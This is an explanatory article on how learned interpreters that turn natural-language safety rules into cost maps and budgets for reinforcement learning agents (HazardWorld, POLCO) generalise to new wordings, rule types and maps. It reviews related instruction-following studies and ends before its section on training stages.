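# How learned constraint interpreters generalize to new rule wordings, new rule types and new maps

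## Rules in words, cost maps and what counts as new

A learned constraint interpreter is a model that takes a rule in ordinary language, usually together with an agent's current observation, and outputs what the rule forbids or the cost of violating it. The agent is a reinforcement learning program, which learns a task by trial and error. Someone would otherwise have to write its safety rules in code or formal logic. The interpreter lets people who can do neither tell the agent what to avoid, provided that the interpreter can handle sentences, kinds of rule and surroundings that were absent from its training.

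The HazardWorld benchmark from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) includes a small gridworld, a flat map of square cells. Some cells hold lava, some water and some grass, and a ball, a box and a key lie among them. The agent moves one cell at a time, sees only the cells around it, and earns points for the objects it collects. Before it sets off, it receives a rule in words, such as "Don't step on lava more than twice."

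To obey, the agent needs two facts from the sentence: the hazard is lava, and the limit is two. It needs to know which of the cells in view are lava. It also has to keep count of its own steps. An interpreter can supply the limit as a number, the budget, and the locations as a cost map, a grid the size of the agent's view with a 1 in every cell that the rule concerns. In a cut-down view, with L for lava, W for water, B for the ball and A for the agent, the result looks like this:

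```
view               cost map
.  .  L  L  .      0  0  1  1  0
.  W  L  .  .      0  0  1  0  0
.  W  A  .  B      0  0  0  0  0
```

The water cells get a 0 because this sentence is only about lava. The same view would need a different map under a different sentence.

### Reward, cost and budget

The agent's behaviour is its policy, written π: a function that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the current observation and, in this setting, the sentence. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, such as 3 points for the key. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over an episode, which is one run through one map. A cost function gives a second number after each action, here 1 for a step onto lava and 0 for anything else. The constrained objective puts these together:

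maximize R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ, x) ] ≤ h(x)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state of the world and the action at step t, x is the sentence, r is the reward, c is the cost, h is the budget, and E is the average over many episodes. The discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes late rewards worth a little less than early ones. Yang and colleagues also write a discount into the cost, but they set it to 1 in their experiments, so the total cost is the number of bad steps. With a discount of 0.99, a lava step a hundred moves into the episode would count as 0.37 of a step, and the total would no longer match a limit such as "twice".

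The penalty c and the limit h both depend on the sentence x, and the interpreter must infer how. Replacing the sentence changes the penalty and the limit but not the reward.

The limit applies only to the average across episodes, which is weaker than what the speaker probably meant. An agent that avoids lava in half its episodes and takes four lava steps in each of the others has an average cost of two, so it meets a budget of two while breaking the rule half the time. Yang and colleagues accept this and leave stricter guarantees to later work.

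### Why cost stays apart from reward

A simpler design would drop the budget and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every lava step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Nobody can tell before training whether a given penalty is too small or too large. Yang and colleagues add that large penalties can produce an agent that does not move.

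A fixed penalty also fits a safety rule poorly, because further caution brings no benefit once the agent has satisfied the rule. If someone permits two steps on lava, they gain nothing when the agent takes only one, but a fixed penalty still pushes the agent to take fewer.

For interpreters, the most important argument is about transfer. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a reward function for assembling one product is little help with another, whereas a cost function for not hitting people is relevant whatever the robot is building. If they are right, an interpreter that has learned what "lava" means can keep that knowledge when the task changes from fetching keys to fetching balls.

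Critics of constrained learning object that it only moves the problem from the reward to the cost function, which someone still has to write and where a mistake also makes the agent unsafe. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. A constraint interpreter is one such method, and it uses sentences as the data.

### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

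A learning algorithm that knows only how to maximize reward needs some way to take the budget into account. The usual device is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, a price per unit of cost. The agent trains on r − λc in place of r, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out, and the algorithm adjusts the price as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − h))

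The step size η is a small positive number. While the average cost exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and λ rises. When the average cost drops below the budget, λ can fall again, though never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the same idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer chooses the acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it.

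In an invented example, three routes lead to the key. Discounting reduces the reward more on longer routes, so the dry route, which is the longest, earns the least reward. The budget is 2, η is 0.04 and the penalty weight starts at zero.

| Route | Lava steps | Reward | Net at λ = 0 | Net at λ = 0.08 | Net at λ = 0.16 | Net at λ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 4 | 2.8 | 2.80 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.84 |
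| Narrow crossing | 2 | 2.4 | 2.40 | 2.24 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| Dry detour | 0 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

At first the agent goes straight across, two steps over the limit, and each update raises λ, the penalty per lava step, by 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. After three updates the narrow crossing becomes the best route. It uses exactly the number of lava steps allowed, so λ stops changing. Suppose λ is then frozen at 0.24 and the agent moves to a map where the three routes earn rewards of 2.8, 2.2 and 1.4. The net values are 1.84, 1.72 and 1.40, so the agent walks straight across the lava again, and the penalty that enforced "twice" on the first map no longer enforces it.

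On 18 simulated robot environments, Ray and colleagues found that adding a multiplier to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, cut the cost above the limit to 2.6% of plain PPO's and the reward to 24%. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the cost and the multiplier oscillating during training. Bista warns that the agent can break the rule while the multiplier is still adjusting.

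The size of the budget also matters a great deal. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on eight tasks with 25 fixed values of the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint penalty) between 0.1 and 10, and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. They also compared rules for updating the multiplier under different budgets. In one navigation task, with the update rule given above, tightening the budget from 25 to 10 cut the average return from 22.8 to 6.6. An interpreter that reads too high a number from a sentence therefore permits harm, and one that reads too low a number can leave the agent nearly useless.

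### From a sentence to a vector

Neural networks work on numbers, so every interpreter has to turn the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. The older tool for this is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network that takes in one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. In simplified form the memory c (a different quantity from the cost) changes like this:

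cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · zₜ

At each word, the network recomputes every quantity on the right except the old memory. The forget gate f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that memory is kept, and the input gate i sets how much of the new content z is added. An output gate controls how much of the memory the network passes on. *xLSTM* (2024) credits the memory cell to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who designed it so that the training signal would not fade over long sequences. Because of this cell, "lava" can still influence the result when the network reaches "twice". But an LSTM that starts from random weights learns its vocabulary only from the training sentences. If "magma" never occurs in them, the network has no useful representation of it.

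A pretrained encoder starts from a better position. It is a network, such as BERT, that has already trained on large text collections before anyone gives it a rule, and in those collections "magma" and "lava" turn up in similar company. To check whether two sentences land close together, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 for (2, 1) and (4, 2), despite their different lengths, and 0 for (2, 1) and (−1, 2).

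Pretraining alone does not make such comparisons reliable. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking, averaging BERT's output vectors scored 54.8 across seven datasets, while averaging older word vectors scored 61.3. After further training on sentence pairs labeled for entailment and contradiction, the base version of their model scored 74.9.

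Their test on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty is closer to the problem of unfamiliar rules. Their base model scored 74.1 when training and test pairs came from the same topics, but 50.7 on a topic left out of training. A version of BERT that read both sentences together, and so could compare them word by word, dropped less, from 74.8 to 57.2. So even a well-trained encoder can lose much of its accuracy when the topic changes, and encoding each sentence as a single vector seems to make the loss worse.

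### New wording, new rule type, new layout

"Generalization" in this field covers at least three different changes between training and test. Suppose an interpreter has trained on rules that limit the number of visits, such as "Don't step on lava more than twice."

- **New wording.** The test sentence is "Your boots will survive two trips through the lava." The meaning is the same, but the prohibition is now implicit. People do write rules this way: one of the crowd workers who wrote sentences for HazardWorld explained a limit of five lava steps by way of special shoes.
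- **New rule type.** The test sentence is "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." The logical form has changed from a count to an order of events. Whether a water cell is forbidden now depends on where the agent has already been, so an interpreter that looks only at the present view cannot produce the right cost map, however well it handles the vocabulary.
- **New layout.** The sentence is the familiar one, but the lava now runs along a corridor that the agent has never entered.

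A new layout is often the mildest of these changes. In Safety Gym, a set of robot environments that Ray and colleagues released, the objects move to new random positions at the start of every episode so that an agent cannot memorize a path. An agent trained this way therefore sees new layouts throughout training. A map with a different size or different graphics is a harder test.

Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. Changing "twice" to "four times" alters the budget but not the rule type. If an agent's training maps had no ice, "Keep off the ice" introduces both an unfamiliar word and an unfamiliar kind of cell. When a test changes both wording and layout, the total number of violations does not show which change caused them.

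### Misreading the sentence and missing the lava

An interpreter can misread a rule, for example by taking "twice" for "three times" or overlooking a "not". It can also understand the rule but fail at grounding, which means connecting the words to the objects, places and events that the agent observes. The distinction between reading errors and grounding errors is a way to compare systems that differ in almost every other respect. It may not correspond to anything inside a neural network that mixes text and observation from its first layers.

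A wrong budget or a wrong cost map can lead to the same violation. Suppose the agent crosses three lava cells under the rule that allows two. If the cost map marks all three cells correctly but the interpreter outputs a budget of three, the agent stays within the budget it received. If the budget is correctly set to two but the map has a 0 at the third lava cell, the agent counts only two lava steps. In both cases the ground-truth cost, which the simulator computes from a hand-coded version of the rule, is three.

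Giving the agent the correct budget by hand can show whether its extra step came from a wrong budget or a wrong cost map. The step should disappear if the budget was at fault and remain if the map was. The HazardWorld interpreter computes the budget from the sentence alone, so a wrong budget has to be a reading error. It computes the cost map from the sentence and the view together, so if the map marks water where it should mark lava, the interpreter may have confused the two words or the two kinds of cell. Running the same view again with a sentence that the interpreter is known to handle can show which it confused.

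The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training on more text can teach an encoder that "magma" means lava, but it cannot teach an interpreter what a lava cell looks like in a particular simulator. Some violations also come from the policy rather than the interpreter. Even with a perfect budget and map, a policy that keeps its cost within the limit only on average will exceed it in some episodes.

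## 2018–2020: Early rule checkers and instruction-following agents

Eight months before the HazardWorld paper appeared, Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler way to make an agent obey a rule in words, in *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*. They argue that engineers often have to adjust a reward function for each new task, whereas people find it fairly easy to say what the agent should not do. Their agent therefore receives its constraint as a sentence, and a second network checks whether it complies. Yang and colleagues describe this constraint checker as judging whether the agent's trajectory, the sequence of states it has passed through, violates the constraint.

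Training a checker of this kind is ordinary classification. Each example consists of a trajectory, a sentence and a label, and the network adjusts its weights until its verdicts match the labels. In a simulator the labels are cheap, because a hand-coded version of the rule can supply them. Three invented examples show what the network has to pick up:

| Trajectory | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
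| grass, lava, lava, key | Don't step on lava more than twice | obeyed |
| lava, grass, lava, lava | Don't step on lava more than twice | violated |
| lava, grass, lava, lava | Don't step on water | obeyed |

The last two rows have the same trajectory and different labels, so a checker that ignored the sentence would get one of them wrong.

The verdict then enters the agent's reward:

r′ = r + r_c

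Here r is the reward for the task and r_c is a negative number when the checker detects a violation. The design is attractive because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on r′. Its weakness, as with any fixed penalty, is that nobody knows the right size in advance. Yang and colleagues identify this conversion of violations into reward penalties as the main difference from HazardWorld, which keeps cost separate from reward.

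A verdict on a whole trajectory suits rules about the order of events, because the checker has access to the agent's earlier actions. It is less useful for diagnosing errors, because a single yes or no doesn't show whether a limit was misread or a lava cell was missed, while a budget and a cost map can.

Prakash and colleagues use "structured" language. A program randomly generates the English constraints for a small gridworld, so they follow set patterns and lack the unusual wordings a person might write. In their abstract, Prakash and colleagues claim that the agent's learning transfers to other tasks. If this holds, the agent can still understand a rule when its goal changes, which is valuable but doesn't test whether it can interpret new wordings or new rule types.

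Better measurements from these years come from agents that follow instructions. Following an instruction differs from avoiding what a constraint forbids, but both require a network to connect a sentence to a scene. The numbers below are dated because they come from small networks, most of which learned every word from scratch. The only pretrained encoder among them is BERT, from 2018.

### A reward model that learns from finished examples

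In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognize whether an agent had carried out an instruction such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks." The shape can lie anywhere on the grid, in any orientation, with blue blocks scattered around it. Without such a network, a programmer would have to write reward code that recognizes every acceptable result.

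Their reward model D takes an instruction c and an image of the grid s, and outputs the probability that s fulfills c. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever D exceeds 0.5. The model learns alongside the agent by minimizing this loss:

L = E[ −log D(c, g) ] + E[ −log(1 − D(c, s)) ]

In the first term, g is a finished state from a fixed set of correct examples, and the loss falls as D gives g a higher probability. In the second, s is a state the agent reached while attempting c, and the loss falls as D gives s a lower probability. People therefore need to supply only examples of success, because the agent's own attempts serve as the failures.

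Using the agent's own states as negative examples becomes a problem once the agent is competent, because many of those states are then correct. Training on them teaches the reward model to reject good work, and the agent gets worse. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by the reward model's score, D, and discard the highest-scoring ones before training. Their best setting kept only the bottom 25% as negative examples, and the reward model's agreement with the true reward then peaked at 99.5%.

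The main test used 990 instructions from a formal grammar. Each uses one of five spatial relations to describe a goal, such as a red circle immediately north of a blue square. The agent completed 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the best agent with a hand-programmed reward. Bahdanau and colleagues then withheld 10% of the instructions from training, and the agent did as well on those as on the rest.

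This result is real but narrow, because the withheld instructions are new combinations of the same few colors, shapes and relations used in the other 891 instructions. The wording cannot vary either, since the grammar fixes how to express each meaning. In most of the experiments, the network's structure also copied that of the instruction, with one small module for "red", another for "circle" and so on, connected in the order that the grammar dictated. A learned interpreter of free text has to learn that structure for itself. A version with an LSTM, which processed the instruction as a plain sequence, reached 97.5% on the relations task, but that figure is not specific to unseen instructions.

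The agent coped less well with a change to the world. After training, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable. Nearly every instruction could still be satisfied, but some of the agent's usual solutions no longer worked, and its success on instructions involving a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and trained the agent further in the altered world, with that model as its only source of reward. Success rose to 69.3%. The reward model could still recognize relations such as "north of" well enough to help the agent adapt. This is fairly good evidence for separating the component that interprets the instruction from the one that acts, as constraint interpreters do, but the agent regained only 17 of the 46 percentage points it had lost.

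A second task, with 36 instructions to build shapes, shows the same division. Bahdanau and colleagues judged 200 final states by eye and found the right shape in 58% of them. The agent succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid and 24% of the time with eight blocks, half of them in the wrong color. In the cluttered episodes, it tended toward the correct arrangement but ran into the other blocks and could not recover. It seems to have understood the instruction well enough but failed to carry it out.

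This reward model evaluates one state at a time, so it could not enforce a rule about the order of events. Early in training it also gave rewards too readily, with false positives of 20–50% depending on the setting. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that this leniency helped, because the agent got some reward before it could do the task properly. But a rule checker that was equally lenient about violations would teach the agent to commit them.

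### "Find a not box"

Agents can recombine some known words more easily than others. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents from scratch in a simulated 3D room, using an LSTM to process the instructions. One agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only 31 of them. When told to lift the other 12, it succeeded almost every time. In a similar test, an agent put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy, though it had previously only lifted those objects.

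The agent did much worse with negation. The room held two objects, and the command was either "find a box" or, in effect, "find something that is not a box." To succeed, the agent had to approach the right object and keep looking at it. In training, it practiced the positive command with every noun, but the negated command with only some of them. The test used negated commands with eight other nouns, including "teddy" and "racket", so the agent had plenty of practice with "not" but had never seen it used with these nouns.

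| Nouns with "not" in training | Accuracy on those nouns | Accuracy on the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With six training nouns, the agent scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it went to the excluded object more often than not. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned each negated phrase as a list of objects, so that "not a book" meant the basketball, bottle, candle, comb or block. It had no such list for "not a teddy", and the word "teddy" presumably led it to the teddy, as it always had. With 100 nouns, a general rule was easier to learn than 100 separate lists.

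The trend is plausible, but the kinds of objects changed along with the number of nouns, so some of the improvement may come from the different objects. The 100-noun list is mostly furniture and household appliances. It shares only nine names with the 40-noun list, which has more cutlery, toiletries and toy vehicles. Even at 0.78, the agent got more than a fifth of the unfamiliar negations wrong, in a room with only two objects to choose from.

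Every sentence in a collection of prohibitions contains, in effect, a negation. An interpreter trained on such a collection can therefore ignore the "don't" in "Don't step on lava," find the word "lava" and still mark the correct cells. This approach fails on a rule such as "Step on nothing but grass." An interpreter that processed language as the six-noun agent did would mark the grass as forbidden, although it is the only safe ground on the map.

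Hill and colleagues also found that the agent's viewpoint can affect generalization as much as the command does. They built a 2D gridworld version of the putting task and trained agents to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on the bed. When tested on putting the other seven there, agents in the 3D room scored 0.63, and agents that saw the whole grid from above scored 0.40. Switching the grid to a five-by-five window centered on the agent raised the score to 0.60. A centered window large enough to show the entire room scored 0.64, so the improvement came from keeping the agent at the same place in its own view, not from a narrow view forcing it to remember more.

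The commands were the same in all the gridworld versions, so the 20-point difference between them cannot come from misreading and should not be attributed to the LSTM. HazardWorld's gridworld also shows the agent only its local surroundings, which may well make its new maps easier than a fixed overhead view would.

### A pretrained encoder and instructions from people

In all of these experiments, the test sentences used words from training. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) tested an agent on new words in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. They used BERT to encode commands for an agent in a simulated room and trained the agent on commands from fixed templates. Then they tested it on synonyms and on commands that people had typed. They kept BERT's weights frozen throughout, because millions of episodes of template language would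 otherwise have fitted the encoder to the templates.

The agent had two tasks. In the first, the command was "Find a X", where X was one of 80 everyday objects, and the agent had to lift the correct one of two objects. In the second, the command was "Put a X on the Y", where the room held three movable objects and the destination was either the bed or the tray. The templates for the putting task used 19 different words, while the people who wrote the test instructions used 180, including some typos.

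The agents differed in how they encoded the sentence. The simplest comparison is between an agent that averaged BERT's output vectors and an otherwise identical one that averaged fixed random vectors. Other agents learned their word representations from scratch, and some trained with "typo noise", which replaced each character with a keyboard neighbor 1% of the time.

| Agent | Find: synonym | Find: human wording | Put: both nouns replaced | Put: human wording |
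|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, random object | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random vectors, averaged | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| From scratch | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| From scratch, typo noise | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BERT, attention layer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| BERT, attention layer, typo noise | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
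| Human players | – | 0.75 | – | 0.69 |

The encoder's contribution is clearest where both nouns change, as when "Put a train on the bed" becomes "Put a locomotive on the bunk." The agents without pretraining did no better than chance, while the agent that averaged BERT's vectors reached an accuracy of 0.57. Part of this gain came from similarities between individual words. An agent that used only BERT's input vectors, which represent each word piece without its context, scored 0.36. The rest came from BERT's processing of the whole sentence.

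BERT mattered less for the putting commands that people typed. The plain BERT agent scored 0.49, below the 0.56 of an agent trained with typo noise but no pretraining. The best agent scored 0.70 by combining BERT, typo noise and an extra trainable attention layer, which let it relate individual words to parts of the image. The same agent scored 0.43 without the noise. Hill and colleagues think that the extra layer overfitted to the templates when there was no noise to prevent it. They note that noise helped even on the synonym tests, which contain no typos.

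Agents trained from scratch did far better on the human wordings than on the double synonyms, probably because many people wrote "mug" or "bed", as the templates did. So although free text from people is a more realistic test, it can be a weaker test of unfamiliar vocabulary.

The best agents matched the human players, but this reflects the test more than the agents' ability. Only five people played, each for about twenty episodes, and they failed mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the objects were hard to identify. Some of the "synonyms" are also strange. The list replaces "switch" with "flower" and "vase" with "flute". It also swaps "pen" with "pencil", although these were separately named objects in the training set, so an agent that had learned its vocabulary perfectly would still lose points.

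The synonym tests changed only the wording of the command, not the objects or the room, so the drop in accuracy roughly measures reading errors. The best putting agent scored 0.98 on the template commands and 0.70 when synonyms replaced both nouns. Without pretraining, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.13, so pretraining removed about two thirds of the loss.

BERT gave no comparable help with grounding, the linking of words to objects. The tests used only kinds of objects that the agent had already handled under their template names. BERT could place "locomotive" close to "train", but the agent had learned what a train looked like only through practice in the room, which took about 30 million episodes for the putting task. In the finding task, agents failed on roughly a tenth of even the template commands. Hill and colleagues suspect that the small vision network could not tell some of the more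 intricate objects apart, a problem that a better text encoder would not have fixed.

The kind of command also stayed the same. People phrased "put this on that" in many ways, but nobody asked the agent to do something at most twice, or only after something else. The tests also included no negated commands, so they don't show whether BERT would have helped with "not a box". Work on written rules took up that question in 2025 and 2026.

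## 2021: How the HazardWorld interpreter turns a sentence into a map of forbidden cells

Yang and colleagues posted their HazardWorld paper in 2020 and published a revised version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Their interpreter takes sentences written by people as input. It marks the dangerous cells in the agent's view while the agent can still walk around them, whereas the checker that Prakash and colleagues built detects whether a trajectory has broken a rule.

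### A map made of number codes

HazardWorld-grid is a 13×13 map whose outer ring is wall, which leaves 121 cells for everything else. In each episode the agent starts at a random place among the lava, water and grass, and can move up, down, left or right. The ball is worth 1 point, the box 2 and the key 3.

The agent sees a window of 7×7 cells. Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld on a simulator that *BabyAI* (2018) introduced for agents that follow instructions, where the window covers the cells in front of the agent. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) explains that three integers describe each cell: the type of object, its color, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The agent's view is therefore a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers.

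This makes grounding far easier than for a robot with a camera. Lava has the same code in every cell of every map, including maps with new layouts, so the interpreter only has to learn which of a few codes belongs to the word "lava".

### Sentences from crowdworkers

For the sentences, Yang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker had to tell another person how to get through the map safely, given a scenario of one of three types:

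| Rule type | What the worker received | Sentences | Distinct words | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgetary (limit on visits) | A hazard and a number from 0 to 5 | 432 | 274 | 9.1 |
| Relational (minimum distance) | A hazard and a distance | 262 | 180 | 9.0 |
| Sequential (order of events) | A trigger and the hazard it activates | 290 | 241 | 10.4 |
| All | | 984 | 526 | 9.4 |

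The workers chose their own words. One turned a limit of four into "Four is the most number of times you can touch water," and another gave grass an explosion radius to express a minimum distance. Some answers were useless, such as "asdf", and others gave real advice unrelated to the scenario, such as avoiding the edge of the map. In the 2020 version, an undergraduate removed the invalid sentences. The 2021 version describes filtering them with a keyword-matching script and then a manual check.

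Each worker started from a known hazard and a known number, so every sentence came with a training label and needed no separate annotation. But the label records what the worker was supposed to express, which may differ from what the sentence says. One relational example says that waters are dangerous and not to cross them. It mentions no distance, and without the prompt anyone would read it as a budgetary rule with a limit of zero. One sequential example warns that you can walk on lava only once, which is effectively a limit on visits.

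The prompts also narrowed the range of sequential rules, because they describe a trigger that makes a block dangerous. Yang and colleagues introduce their problem with the reverse case, a rule against visiting lava before water, in which touching the water lifts the prohibition. An interpreter that has learned only that triggers create danger would forbid lava after the agent touches water instead of before.

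### From five numbers to a mask

The system that obeys these sentences is called POLCO, short for Policy Optimization with Language Constraints. It consists of an interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter produces a cost map, which Yang and colleagues call the constraint mask, and a budget, which they call the threshold. For budgetary and relational rules, the mask takes shape in these stages:

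```
sentence, through an LSTM          5 numbers
the same 5 numbers in every cell   7 × 7 × 5
the agent's view                   7 × 7 × 3
the two blocks joined              7 × 7 × 8
mask, after further layers         7 × 7
```

An embedding layer turns each word into a vector, and an LSTM compresses the sequence of vectors into five numbers. Five can be enough for a budgetary rule because the mask depends only on which of three hazards the sentence names. A separate network handles the limit of two or four.

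The program then copies the five numbers that represent the rule into each of the 49 cells, beside the three integers that describe what is there. Each cell now has eight numbers, which let the network compare the rule with the cell's contents. If the five numbers represent a lava rule and the three integers represent lava, the mask should have a 1 in that cell.

A convolutional layer makes the comparison. It slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the grid and computes the same weighted sum at each position, so what it learns about lava in one corner of the view also applies in the others. Dense layers follow, in which every output depends on every input, and a final step arranges the outputs as a 7×7 grid of probabilities. Because the dense layers have separate weights for each position, they have to learn from examples that lava matters in all 49 cells, and the random maps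 provide those examples.

A second LSTM processes the same sentence, without the view, and dense layers turn its output into a single number, the threshold. The two LSTMs share no weights, so one can handle "lava" correctly while the other gets "twice" wrong.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate interpreter for each rule type, so someone has to classify a sentence as budgetary, relational or sequential before POLCO can process it. This is trivial in the benchmark, where the type is known in advance, but the sentence about waters shows that it would not always be trivial elsewhere. POLCO also has no interpreter for sentences of a fourth type.

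### A memory for rules about order

The mask for a sequential rule has to change with the agent's history. Under the crowdworker's rule "Water will trigger grass to become dangerous," the grass cells should be 0 until the agent steps on water and 1 afterward.

Yang and colleagues handle this by adding another LSTM just before the mask. Its input is the vector that the convolutional network computes from the view and the sentence, and it updates its memory once per move, whereas the LSTM that processes the sentence updates once per word. Without a list of the cells that the agent has visited, the new LSTM must learn from a series of views to detect that the agent has touched water, retain that information for the rest of the episode, and then mark the grass.

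Counting visits also requires a memory, but POLCO does not learn this one. A few lines of ordinary code start a counter at zero and add 1 whenever the agent enters a cell marked by the mask. A budgetary rule with a new limit therefore only requires the threshold network to output a different number, whereas a sequential rule relies on a learned memory.

### The two losses and their labels

Training the mask network is a matter of classifying cells. Let y be the correct label of a cell, 1 or 0, and ŷ the probability that the network gives it. The loss is the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the cells of the view and over all the examples:

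L_mask = −E[ (1/49) Σ ( y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero in any cell. For a lava cell under a lava rule, y is 1 and the cell contributes −log ŷ. This contribution is 0.11 if the network gives the cell a 0.9 probability of being forbidden and 2.30 if it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. All 49 cells have equal weight, so missing lava directly in front of the agent raises the loss no more than missing it in a far corner, although the first mistake is much more likely to cause a violation.

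The threshold network minimizes the squared difference between the true limit h and its prediction ĥ:

L_threshold = E[ (h − ĥ)² ]

If the limit is two, a prediction of one or three gives a loss of 1, and a prediction of five gives a loss of 9. Errors of the same size therefore get the same loss whether the predicted limit is too strict or too lenient, although only a limit that is too lenient permits harm. POLCO slightly favors stricter limits in a later step, where it rounds the prediction down before passing it to the final layers of the policy network. A prediction of 1.9 for "twice" becomes 1.

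Yang and colleagues collected training data using an agent that moved at random. They drew a sentence from the training set, generated a map and recorded 200 steps, then repeated this 5,000 times, collecting up to a million views. The simulator has the true code of every cell, and the scenario behind each sentence specifies the hazard and the limit, so a program can fill in the correct mask and threshold for every view.

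The interpreter thus depends on the kind of hand-coded rules it is meant to replace, because someone had to write code for every rule in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training without explicit labels as future work. In the 2020 version, they also mention pretrained language models such as BERT as a way to reduce this dependence.

### The budget mask, and one rule worked through

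The constraint mask shows where the lava is but not how many lava steps the agent has left. For that, the policy network receives a second grid of the same size, the budget mask. In each cell that contains the hazard, its value is

M_B = (cost so far) − ĥ

and it is 0 in all other cells. The value starts at minus the budget and rises by 1 with each step onto the hazard.

In this example, the rule is "Don't step on lava more than twice," and the interpreter correctly identifies both the lava cells and the limit. In the invented map below, K is the key, B the ball, W water and A the agent. The agent can reach the key in two moves across the lava or six moves around it.

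```
Before the first step on lava

map                constraint mask    budget mask
.  .  K  .  .      0  0  0  0  0      0  0  0  0  0
.  L  L  L  .      0  1  1  1  0      0 -2 -2 -2  0
W  .  A  .  B      0  0  0  0  0      0  0  0  0  0

After one step up, onto the middle lava cell

map                constraint mask    budget mask
.  .  K  .  .      0  0  0  0  0      0  0  0  0  0
.  L  A  L  .      0  1  1  1  0      0 -1 -1 -1  0
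W  .  .  .  B      0  0  0  0  0      0  0  0  0  0
```

The map stays still here to make the grids easier to compare, but the agent's real view moves with the agent. The constraint mask is the same before and after because the lava has not moved. The budget mask goes from −2 to −1 in all three lava cells, including the two the agent has not touched, because the limit covers lava as a whole. The water cell is 0 throughout.

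The agent takes the key and comes back the same way, which is its second lava step. The values on the lava then continue like this:

| Lava steps so far | Constraint mask on lava | Budget mask on lava | One more lava step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | allowed |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | allowed |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | breaks the rule |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | breaks it again |

In the third row, the agent has just used up its budget, and the formula makes the budget mask 0 on the lava as well as everywhere else. The budget mask therefore stops showing where the lava is just when the lava becomes forbidden. Under a rule that bans lava outright, this happens from the first move. The policy network has to combine the two masks and learn that the agent must avoid any cell with a 1 in the constraint mask and a 0 in the budget mask.

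The counter relies on the predicted mask, so an error in the mask also makes the budget wrong. If the mask misses a lava cell, the agent can cross that cell without using any of its budget.

Yang and colleagues note that with a single rule per episode, the budget mask is a scaled copy of the constraint mask. The two would differ more if several rules applied at once, because lava and water could have different remaining allowances. The design can combine rules simply by adding their constraint masks, without retraining the policy for each combination as earlier methods required.

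### What the policy network receives

The policy network joins the agent's view with both masks, which gives five numbers per cell. Convolutional and dense layers reduce this 7×7×5 block to a vector of five numbers. The network then adds the rounded threshold to this vector and computes a probability for each of the four moves. The budget mask already includes the threshold, but Yang and colleagues found that the convolution could weaken its signal, so they supply it again.

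The policy network never receives the sentence. Its only information about the rule is two grids and a number, so any part of the sentence that fits neither a map of cells nor a count is lost. But two sentences that produce the same masks and threshold lead to the same behavior, so unusual wording cannot cause errors in the policy if the interpreter has handled it correctly.

### Two stages of training

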